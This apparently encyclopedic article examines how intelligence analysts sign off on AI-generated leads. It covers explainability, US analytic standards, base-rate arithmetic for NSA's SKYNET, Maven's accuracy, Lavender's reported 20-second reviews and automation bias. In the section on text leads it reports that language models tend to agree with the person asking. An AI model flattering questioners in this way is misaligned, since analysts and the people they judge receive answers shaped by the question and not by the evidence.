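# Human accountability for algorithmic recommendations: analysts who sign off on machine-generated leads

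## The analyst's signature and the problem of an unexplained recommendation

Intelligence agencies use software to search more records, images and messages than their staff could review. The software generates leads, which are people, places, objects or events that may deserve further investigation or action. An analyst decides what to do with each lead. If a lead contributes to a report, a named person signs off on the report, approving it for others to rely on. Human accountability for algorithmic recommendations concerns who must answer for such a report when it proves wrong, and what that person could have known about the software's output before signing.

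In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, called for proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives as its first example an analyst who receives recommendations from a "big data analytics algorithm" and needs to understand why it picked out certain activity. The programme's manager, David Gunning, later told The Washington Times (2018) that analysts "have to put their names on recommendations, but they don't always understand why" the system raised a flag.

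DARPA traced the problem to the success of machine learning. Older AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps. Systems that learn from data build their own internal representations, which made them more effective but much harder to read. DARPA's explainable AI programme aimed to create systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Gunning and Aha reported in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that eleven teams were building such systems in one of three ways. Some modified neural networks so that their internal features matched things people can name. Others used models with a more readable structure. The rest left the original system unchanged and inferred an approximate model of it from how its outputs changed with its inputs.

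An approximation of that kind is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. It may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the output. Gunning conceded in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that the inferred model may differ from the algorithm inside the black box. He also told The Washington Times that explanations leave the number of false alarms unchanged. DARPA hoped that explanations would help analysts get better at sorting true leads from false ones, and the teams began to test this formally in autumn 2018.

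### From a lead to a signed report

Analysts assess what foreign states, organisations and people can do and intend to do, to inform officials' decisions. US intelligence agencies make no policy recommendations, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common rules for them. The recommendations Gunning had in mind are narrower and concern what to look at or report.

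Suppose a system searches customs records, ship movements and company registers, and flags a freight company as a possible supplier to a foreign weapons programme. The analyst sees the company's name and a score of 0.91. Nobody has yet found out anything about the company. According to DARPA, the analyst next discards false alarms, watches for drift in the model's performance, and judges whether the flagged item supports or contradicts the hypotheses under study. The analyst then either devotes more resources to the item or reports it as supporting evidence.

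An analyst can treat a flag as a lead and look for evidence elsewhere, or report the flag itself as evidence. In the second case, the conclusion rests partly on the system's output, and the analyst will have a harder time justifying it without the system's reasons.

The draft then goes to review. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, defines a disseminated product as one that an agency's analytic staff created and the agency "reviewed or validated" before sending it outside. The directive does not specify who must do the reviewing. It does require numbered endnotes that let a reader find each source, and the agency must keep the sourced version as a document of record. In a crisis, an agency may release the report without full sourcing if it reissues a complete version within 30 days.

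Officials and commanders act on the reports they receive. In 2026, the US military nearly acted on a false report about a Chinese ship, which involved AI according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. ODNI and the agencies often evaluate reports against the common standards after release, by reviewing samples of finished products.

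### What Directive 203 asks of a report

Congress ordered the agencies to adopt those standards for sound analysis after two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. ODNI issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and replaced the text in January 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine "tradecraft standards", which govern how a report presents its evidence and reasoning.

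The standard on uncertainty is the most exact. A report that states a probability must use fixed terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how well the evidence, the logic and the analyst's knowledge support the judgment. A report may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief, however, that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the probability framework. National Intelligence University researchers also found that agencies interpreted confidence inconsistently because the directive had not defined its levels.

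Five of the nine standards cause trouble when a lead arrives without reasons. For the freight company, the position would be roughly this:

| What the report should do | What the analyst can supply | What the analyst cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources and methods behind a judgment, and their quality | The name of the system and the databases it searches | Which records raised the score, and whether those records were accurate and current |
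| State likelihood and confidence, and the basis for both | The score, and the system's past error rate if someone has measured it | The causes of uncertainty in this particular case |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | A plain statement that the flag came from a machine | Where recorded fact ends and the model's inference begins |
| Assess plausible alternatives | Innocent explanations that occur to the analyst | Whether the pattern behind the flag fits those explanations equally well |
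| Support the judgment with coherent reasoning and acknowledge contrary information | An argument from evidence found separately | The step from the records to the flag, and any records that lowered the score |

An analyst can still use an unexplained lead. Directive 203 governs the analyst's judgment, so an analyst who treats the flag as a pointer, finds invoices and shipping papers, and builds the case from them could meet every standard without learning why the flag appeared. Investigators treat anonymous tips in much the same way.

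An analyst trying to corroborate a lead without knowing which records raised the score cannot tell whether a newly found shipping paper is new evidence or the same paper that set off the flag. If it is the same paper, a report that cites both the flag and the paper counts the same evidence twice. So even a careful analyst needs to know something about what went into the lead, though not necessarily how the model weighed it.

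In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior analyst in the US government, took two of the nine standards and worked out what a generative AI tool must do for its user to meet them. The tool must cite its source documents, so that the analyst can recreate the finding, and it must separate facts from descriptions that already contain a judgment. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over, a tool that condenses this to "drove evasively" has made a judgment that the analyst was supposed to make. McMahon concluded that analysts whose tools lack these abilities are unlikely to meet the standards.

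McMahon also proposed adding to Directive 203 a requirement that analysts who use generative AI rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would settle who is responsible for the analysis, but it would not by itself enable anyone to explain an opaque lead. McMahon looked to better tool design and training for that. AI already sorts and processes much of the material that analysts search, however, so an analyst may not know that a machine shaped the evidence, and training may not solve this problem.

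Citation rules help with part of this problem. Federal News Network reported that a standard ODNI signed in December 2024 tells intelligence officers how to cite AI services, including classification models and generative systems. A sample citation reproduced by Babel Street, a vendor, records the platform and the full prompt. This provides some of a claim's provenance, the record of the sources and processing steps it came from. A reader can see what someone asked and which system produced the answer, but not which documents shaped it.

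### Questioning a source, a colleague and a system

An analyst who doubts a colleague's claim can ask why the colleague believes it and what other explanations they considered. The analyst can then test the answer by reading the document the colleague relied on, or by changing one fact and asking whether the conclusion still holds. When information comes from a human source, the analyst will also want to know how the source got it and what the source stands to gain. ODNI lists access, motivation, possible bias and expertise among the factors that a source description may cover.

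Questioning people about their reasons is useful even though they misremember them and some lie, because a second question can expose an inconsistency in the first answer, and an outside record may confirm or refute it.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants (Gunning, 2016), lists the questions that users would want to ask an AI system. The first two are "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", and the others concern when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Test records can partly answer the questions about success and failure, even where nobody can explain an individual flag, but the analyst cannot learn from them why this freight company is on the list.

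How well an analyst can answer the "why" questions depends on the system. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no conditions, lets the analyst see which conditions produced the flag and which would have to change to remove it. A neural network that returns only a score doesn't show this. If the interface allows it, the analyst can still delete one shipment from the company's record, run the system again and see whether the score falls. An analyst who receives only a finished list of flags cannot run this test.

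Gunning gave AFCEA an example of what such probing can reveal. Researchers had trained a system to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it mostly gave the right answer. When they checked which parts of the picture it relied on, they found that it was responding to snow, which appeared in every wolf photograph and none of the husky photographs. Someone who knows this can anticipate that the system may label a husky in snow as a wolf.

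A language model answers any question in fluent sentences, which makes it seem the easiest system to question. The analyst can check the documents it cites, but can't check its statements about its own reasoning in the same way. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun et al., 2026) acknowledges a continuing debate over whether such rationales are faithful.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a US directive issued after October 2024, requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI-derived recommendations when appropriate. An analyst can reject a lead without knowing why the tool produced it, but needs some access to its basis to challenge it. Without that access, the analyst can do little more than accept or discard the lead.

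### Who answers, and for what

People often use "accountability" loosely to praise open or well-run institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which later work on AI has taken up, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. They need not follow in every case, but for Bovens their possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. Publishing a system's documentation is therefore not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it and nobody has to answer for it.

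For a signed report, the analyst is the actor, and the forum might be a supervisor, an inspector general or a congressional committee. The system may give the analyst no explanation for its recommendation, or an unfaithful one, but the analyst still owes the forum an explanation. Without the system's reasons, the analyst can describe the checks they made and the evidence they found, and can be judged on them, but cannot tell the forum why the system flagged this company in the first place.

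The forum cannot substitute the system for the analyst. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the legal personhood that a real actor would need. They suggest treating a model as a "proxy actor" whose written rationales auditors can inspect, but stress that this is an auditing method and does not imply that the model is culpable.

People other than the analyst are also involved, including those who built the model, those who supplied its data, the manager who bought it, and the reviewer who passed the draft. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and argues that it is fairer to judge officials by what each contributed than by the position each held. A signature helps the forum by giving it a name, but it is stronger evidence of the signer's position than of their contribution.

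Accountability is also easy to confuse with moral responsibility, blame and liability. Suppose that after the report on the freight company goes out, the government freezes the company's assets, then learns that the company is innocent and that a clerk had entered another firm's shipments under its name. The analyst is accountable, whether or not they did anything wrong, because they must explain the decision to sign to a review board and may lose a promotion over it. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. People usually take it to require control and knowledge, so it depends on whether the analyst could have discovered the clerk's mistake and had reason to look. Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and is at fault for the result, and the board may be mistaken if it blames the analyst. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.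 If the law imposes one regardless of fault, the agency may owe the company money even after the board has cleared everyone who handled the report.

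## What a machine-generated lead tells the analyst

Software that produces leads usually works in five stages. It collects data, reduces the data to features a model can use, computes a score, applies a threshold or a ranking, and puts whatever passes into an analyst's queue. Each stage discards information, and the analyst normally sees only the result.

The public record of this process is unusually full for SKYNET, a programme the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, in which NSA analysts described their tests in June 2012. SKYNET is much simpler than current systems, but it went through the same five stages, and the slides include error rates.

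### From phone records to a queue

SKYNET's data were call metadata, which record a phone's contacts and movements but not what anyone said. The NSA scanned about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as a phone number or SIM card number) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Some people carry several phones and some families share one, so the link between a selector and a person is already uncertain at this stage. Data can also be out of date. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials blamed outdated maps for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

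The NSA then turned each selector's records into 80 features. The Intercept (2015) listed some of the behaviours from a related presentation, including frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets, receiving calls without making any, visiting airports and travelling overnight. The features leave out the reason for a trip, and no later stage can recover it, so a trip to Lahore to deliver a message produces the same values as one to interview a source.

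The NSA's first model scored each selector by how close it came to the average features of known couriers. It performed badly, flagging 20 per cent of ordinary selectors at a setting that found half of the known couriers. The analysts then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. Unlike a single small tree, the combined vote doesn't show which behaviours raised the score, so identifying them requires a post-hoc explanation.

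A score is also not necessarily a probability. The 0.91 beside the freight company's name might mean that 91 per cent of the model's decision trees classified it as a match. It would mean a 91 per cent chance only if someone had checked that about 91 in every 100 companies with that score turn out to be suppliers. Developers often train models on samples with a far higher proportion of real cases than the population, which makes the raw scores too high to read as probabilities.

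With a threshold, the software flags every case that scores above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off produces fewer false positives but misses more real cases. The NSA analysts reported that their model flagged very few ordinary selectors, but only "if we're allowed to miss half of" the couriers. With a ranking, the software sorts all the cases by score and passes on the top 100 or 500. This fills the queue even if none of the cases are real, so some phone would have come first even if Pakistan had contained no couriers.

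The analyst may see only a name, a rank and a label. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that in Maven, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, a lead can be a yellow box around an object in satellite imagery or drone video. The box doesn't show how many cases the system searched or how often it errs, and the analyst needs both to judge how likely the lead is to be right.

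### The chance that a flag is right

Three quantities determine that chance. The detection rate, s, is the share of real cases that the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of other cases that it flags. The base rate, π, is the share of real cases in the population searched. In a population of N, the system correctly flags sπN cases and wrongly flags f(1 − π)N. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives the chance that a flagged case is real:

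sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The NSA had seven known courier phones. Its analysts held out one at a time, trained the random forest on the rest, and checked whether it could find the held-out phone among 100,000 randomly chosen selectors, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. When they set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers, it flagged 0.18 per cent of the random selectors. The detection rate s is therefore 0.5 and the false-positive rate f is 0.0018. Nobody knew how many couriers there were, so the base rate π has to be an assumption.

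Suppose that 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, which makes π about 0.0000018. The system would flag 50 of them, along with 0.18 per cent of the other selectors, or about 99,000. Of the 99,050 flags, 50 would be correct, or about one in 2,000. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) gives the same figure of 99,000 but treats it as a number of people, whereas the NSA was counting selectors.

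The NSA later added training examples and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent, again while missing half of the couriers. That would reduce the false flags to about 4,400. The share of correct flags still depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers:

| Assumed courier selectors among 55 million | Correct flags at 0.18% false positives | Correct flags at 0.008% false positives |
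|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 100 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 10 |

Even in the most favourable case, nine flags in ten are wrong. A flag is still informative, because at the higher error rate the model is about 280 times as likely to flag a courier's phone as an ordinary one. With 100 couriers, a flag raises the chance that the phone's user is a courier from 1 in 550,000 to 1 in 2,000. That may justify a closer look, but it falls far short of a reportable judgment. Under Directive 203, "likely" begins at 55 per cent. To reach that threshold, the analyst would need evidence, independent of the phone records, that was about 2,400 times as probable if the person was a courier as if they were not.

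How often a flag is right depends as much on the population searched as on the software. Suppose a system with SKYNET's original error rates searched 2,000 freight companies, all of which already trade with a sanctioned manufacturer. If 20 of them supply the weapons programme, the system would flag ten suppliers and three or four innocent firms, so about three flags in four would be right. An analyst reviewing these flags might see the same score on the screen as an analyst reviewing SKYNET's, even though the flags are not equally likely to be right.

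That example assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same in the new population, and it may not. Innocent firms that trade with a sanctioned manufacturer probably resemble real suppliers more closely than a random firm does. The NSA had this problem with its first model. In early experiments, the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 10 to 20 per cent at the setting where they were equal. The model did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with selectors that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

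The SKYNET figures are uncertain because they rest on few cases. The test found half of seven couriers, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 per cent. The false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent amounts to eight selectors in the test sample of 100,000.

The 99,000 flags are also hypothetical. In the live data, the NSA's analysts reported that the agency already had 21 of the top 500 selectors under surveillance. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, and the analysts took this to mean they were "on the right track". But the NSA watches many people who are not couriers, and the visible part of the list included members of the Taliban and of Pakistan's own intelligence service. The extra training examples came from earlier NSA reports that contained the word "courier", and the analysts had kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns.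 If some of the 21 were among those examples, the model had found phones it was trained on. So the test on live data doesn't show how many of the top 500 were couriers either.

### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

Among the selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide shows his photograph and his number on a US terrorist watch list, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, The Intercept reported. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The security analyst Peter Bergen, who had known him for more than a decade, called him "a first class journalist". The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) objected to treating a respected reporter's newsgathering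 as evidence of terrorism.

SKYNET may have worked as its designers intended. They built it to find phones that "behave similarly" to couriers' phones, and a reporter who travels to meet militants does behave somewhat like a courier who carries their messages. None of the behaviours known to have gone into the score shows why someone travels, so the score could not separate the two. Anyone who knew Zaidan's job could have seen an innocent explanation at once. The NSA knew his job, but its analysts still presented him as an example of what the programme could find.

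But the accusation probably did not originate with SKYNET. Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the government had a file on him before the programme scored his phone. The slides contain no evidence for the listing, and the NSA and ODNI declined to explain it. If the listing also rested on Zaidan's calls and travel, the high score beside it was not independent evidence.

News coverage linked SKYNET to drone strikes, and the data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the NSA's method in Ars Technica. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian and questioned whether anyone had used SKYNET's results to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts the exchange and considers it much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources for human analysts and commanders. The NSA's analysts called their findings "preliminary", which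 is consistent with that view. Nextgov compared SKYNET to the software that businesses use to find sales leads.

A ranking of whom to look at next is not a decision to strike, and a low success rate can be acceptable if the next check takes little effort and does no harm. In Afghanistan, for example, the US military used a system to predict which areas were at risk of insurgent attack, and analysts concentrated on those areas. According to *Raven Sentry*, an article from the US Army War College, people continued to make the decisions. A wrong prediction wasted some of the analysts' attention.

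A wrong flag matters more when it falls on a person, because the next step may be surveillance. Calling a flag a starting point doesn't settle how much weight it carries later. Just Security pointed out that informants make mistakes too, and that the legal issue is how much weight people give any uncertain source when they decide whom to target. Outsiders can't tell how much weight SKYNET's results received. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". He was not describing SKYNET, but his remark shows that metadata was used for more than opening inquiries.

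### Leads in the form of text

Language models now produce or assemble some leads. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, describes a narrower role. In an interview with Jon Bateman, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that the language models speed up the process around the targets but do not find them in images.

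CSIS describes two further uses of language models. A model can look for patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections, and it can answer questions about documents that users upload. Both uses change how a lead is made. The system gathers records or passages that seem relevant, and the model writes an answer from them and from what it learned in training. The analyst receives sentences instead of the score an older system would have supplied.

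For the freight company, the answer might read, "The company has shipped machine parts to a front for the weapons programme since 2023." A customs record might support the shipments, and a newspaper article might identify the front company. The model may have inferred that the buyer in the record and the firm in the article were the same, but the answer combines all of this in one confident sentence. Even if the system cites both documents, the provenance is incomplete because neither contains the inference that joins them. A reader who checks the citations could find that both are genuine and still miss an error in that inference.

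A text answer also omits uncertainty that a scored system would have kept. Suppose the model summarises five vehicle detections as "a convoy of five missile launchers", without the five separate scores the analyst could have seen. If each detection has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent.

With scored leads, someone can raise the threshold to get fewer, more reliable flags. A text answer usually has no such setting. The analyst can ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text and can't be used as an error rate unless someone has compared such replies with the facts. Manson also warned that models tend to agree with the person asking. An analyst who asks whether the company supplies the weapons programme may therefore get a different answer from one who asks what the company does.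 GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an interview with Manson, stated that the US military knows about this tendency and about hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, but does not yet have sufficient fixes for either.

The formula above is useful for such a lead only if someone has measured the error rates. In the SKYNET example, with 100 couriers, changing f from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent changes the answer from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 90, so an analyst who guesses f is in effect guessing the answer. With a language model, it is not even obvious what to count, because a paragraph may contain five true claims and one false one, and the set of cases that the model "searched" changes with every question.

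An agency could still measure the share of correct leads directly, without the formula, by collecting the questions its analysts ask, having specialists check a sample of the answers against the sources, and recording how many leads were correct. The result would apply only to similar questions, similar material and the same model, and models change. CSIS reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after a contract dispute, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. An error rate measured with Claude would not apply to the model that replaced it.

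### What agencies have disclosed about accuracy

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old and concern object recognition. In its first combat trials, which began in December 2017, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a 2024 DeepLearning.AI summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was trained largely on desert scenes and did worse in other settings.

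The tests may have used different objects and conditions, so the fall from 80 to 60 per cent does not show that Maven got worse. Neither figure can go into the formula on its own. If "60 per cent" means that the system found 60 of every 100 objects present, it is a detection rate, and does not show how many empty patches of ground the system also flagged. Overall accuracy is even less informative when real cases are rare. With 100 couriers among 55 million selectors, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9998 per cent accurate.

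Manson's reporting gives some idea of how performance has varied since. When the US military used Maven to help Ukraine in early 2022, the models performed poorly with snow and tanks, and engineers gathered new images and retrained them overnight. More recently, developers tried to put target recognition on drones for use against Chinese ships. By 2025 the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson concluded that the effort had not succeeded. These accounts show that a performance figure from one setting is a poor guide to performance in another, though they do not give a current error rate.

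The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, evidently measures its models' performance. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that "there are some metrics". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency set formal evaluation criteria, created a standard model card (a document that describes a model), and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". An analyst with access to the model card may know much more than the public about how often the yellow boxes are wrong.

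Figures on speed are easier to find than figures on accuracy. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. That increase leaves less time to check each target. CSIS cites exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. It concludes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it provides no error rate to support the claim about rigour. If the share of wrong leads stays the same while output rises fivefold, the number of wrong leads also rises fivefold.

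Even a correct detection may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three agricultural labourers home from work. The attack killed two of them, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of object recognition would count Maven's detection as a success because there was a vehicle, and such a test does not cover who is inside or what they are doing.

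Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, but that does not show that Maven caused the rise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the companion version of the investigation, notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. Without such records, outsiders cannot test the military's claims for the system or the case against it.

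Other agencies disclose even less. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 survey by the campaign group Privacy International, covers intelligence agencies' use of AI, with a focus on the United Kingdom. The group found that the agencies work "almost entirely in secret". It had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, so it could say only that the tools can "likely" map relationships, predict movements and identify intelligence targets. Researchers who must infer what a system does cannot say how often it is wrong. The analyst who signs the report may be able to find out, but only if the agency has measured the error rate for that kind of lead and lets the analyst see it.

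## How analysts review leads, and why they approve wrong ones

The more leads there are in the queue, the less time an analyst can spend on each. If a system sends 1,000 leads a day to 20 analysts who each work eight hours, each analyst has 50 leads to review and at most 9.6 minutes for each. At 20 seconds per lead, one analyst could get through all 1,000 in less than six hours.

The figures reported for Maven before it had language models are roughly this size. At the later rate of 5,000 targets a day, 20 analysts would each have less than two minutes per target.

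An analyst reviewing the flag on the freight company could read the name and the score in 20 seconds. In 9.6 minutes, they could also open a customs record, compare the company's name with the register and look for one other source, but they probably wouldn't discover that a clerk had entered another firm's shipments under the company's name.

Analysts don't have to divide their time equally. One who discards 45 of the 50 leads after 20 seconds each has about an hour and a half for each of the other five. This works if a glance is enough to recognise a false alarm. A real lead among the 45 would also be discarded after 20 seconds, but the analyst approves only leads they have examined closely. Approving a lead after a quick look is riskier. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI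 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Lavender and the 20-second review

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used there, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army let officers adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone. One officer said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he or she normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Abraham reported that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

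Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, as Woodcock and Rehak explained in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The score measures how closely the person's data resemble those of a few confirmed militants. The military can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly ten hours per officer for a team of 20. At 9.6 minutes per name, the same team would need 37 eight-hour days. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list. Confirming that a target is male does not show that he is a militant, so the check would have left nearly all of these errors in place unless many of those people were women. The error rate also depends on the threshold, so if it was 10 per cent at one setting, it would probably be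 higher at a more permissive one.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement published in full by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

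The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the journalists Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on the testimony of Israeli soldiers. Israel's military (IDF) replied that it "categorically rejects these allegations" and that nobody could verify who the anonymous witnesses were. A military official added that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses had worked only in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the military later issued a longer rebuttal, denying that it had let AI select targets.

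The two accounts are partly compatible. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, found them "at least partially consonant" and said the decisive issue was whether anyone vets a target after the machine's initial assessment. A directive that requires independent examination doesn't show that officers carried one out. An officer who saw only the first stage might also not know about later checks, though Abraham's source described the 20 seconds as coming before the authorisation of a bombing.

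The evidence for the 20-second figure is thin. Abraham attributes it to one officer's own practice, although more of the six support the wider claim that checking was weak. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the military technology researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin judge that initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully test the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

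The number of strikes does not show whether the reviews were hasty either, because that depends on how many people did them and what they had to check, and the public accounts give neither. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when people approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human sign-off reveals "remarkably little" about who is being killed and why. He notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day. If 20 reviewers had each worked eight hours a day, they could have spent about 22 minutes on each target.

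If Abraham's account is right, the officers were following a policy. When commanders have approved the list in advance and officers have no duty to look at the underlying intelligence, an officer may approve a wrong name without particularly trusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is senior decisions, not operator bias. More time would help analysts less if they see no reason to check.

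### Automation bias

Psychologists call the second problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. A person who acts on a wrong recommendation makes an error of commission. For example, the analyst signs a report on the freight company because the system flagged it, even though the shipping papers in the file name a different firm. An error of omission is missing something because the system raised no alert. For example, a second company is shipping missile parts, but the analyst never opens its records, which are in the same database, because the company isn't in the queue.

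A sign-off can catch only errors in the leads that the system produces. Nobody signs off on the companies it leaves out, so the record contains no decision about them to question later.

The false report about a Chinese ship that nearly led to US military action in 2026 may have involved an error of commission. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls it "a textbook example" of automation bias. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since Keating also notes that CNN's report did not establish how the analyst had used AI. The analyst might have trusted a false answer, misread a correct one or asked a leading question. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment"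 while seeing less of the data behind it.

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct leads in a row reasonably expects the next one to be correct and becomes less vigilant.

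Analysts also approve wrong leads for a statistical reason. When fewer leads are wrong, a larger share of an analyst's objections are mistaken, even if the analyst is just as skilled. Suppose an analyst catches 80 per cent of wrong leads but also objects to 5 per cent of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 leads are wrong, the analyst makes 80 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones, so about 64 per cent of the objections are right. If only ten are wrong, the analyst makes eight justified objections and about 50 mistaken ones, so about six in seven objections are wrong. Colleagues will learn to discount these objections, and the analyst may learn to stop making them.

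Finding each error also takes longer as errors become rarer. If a check takes ten minutes and catches 80 per cent of wrong leads, an analyst finds one about every two hours when 10 per cent of leads are wrong. When 1 per cent are wrong, finding one takes almost 21 hours of checking, or more than two and a half working days.

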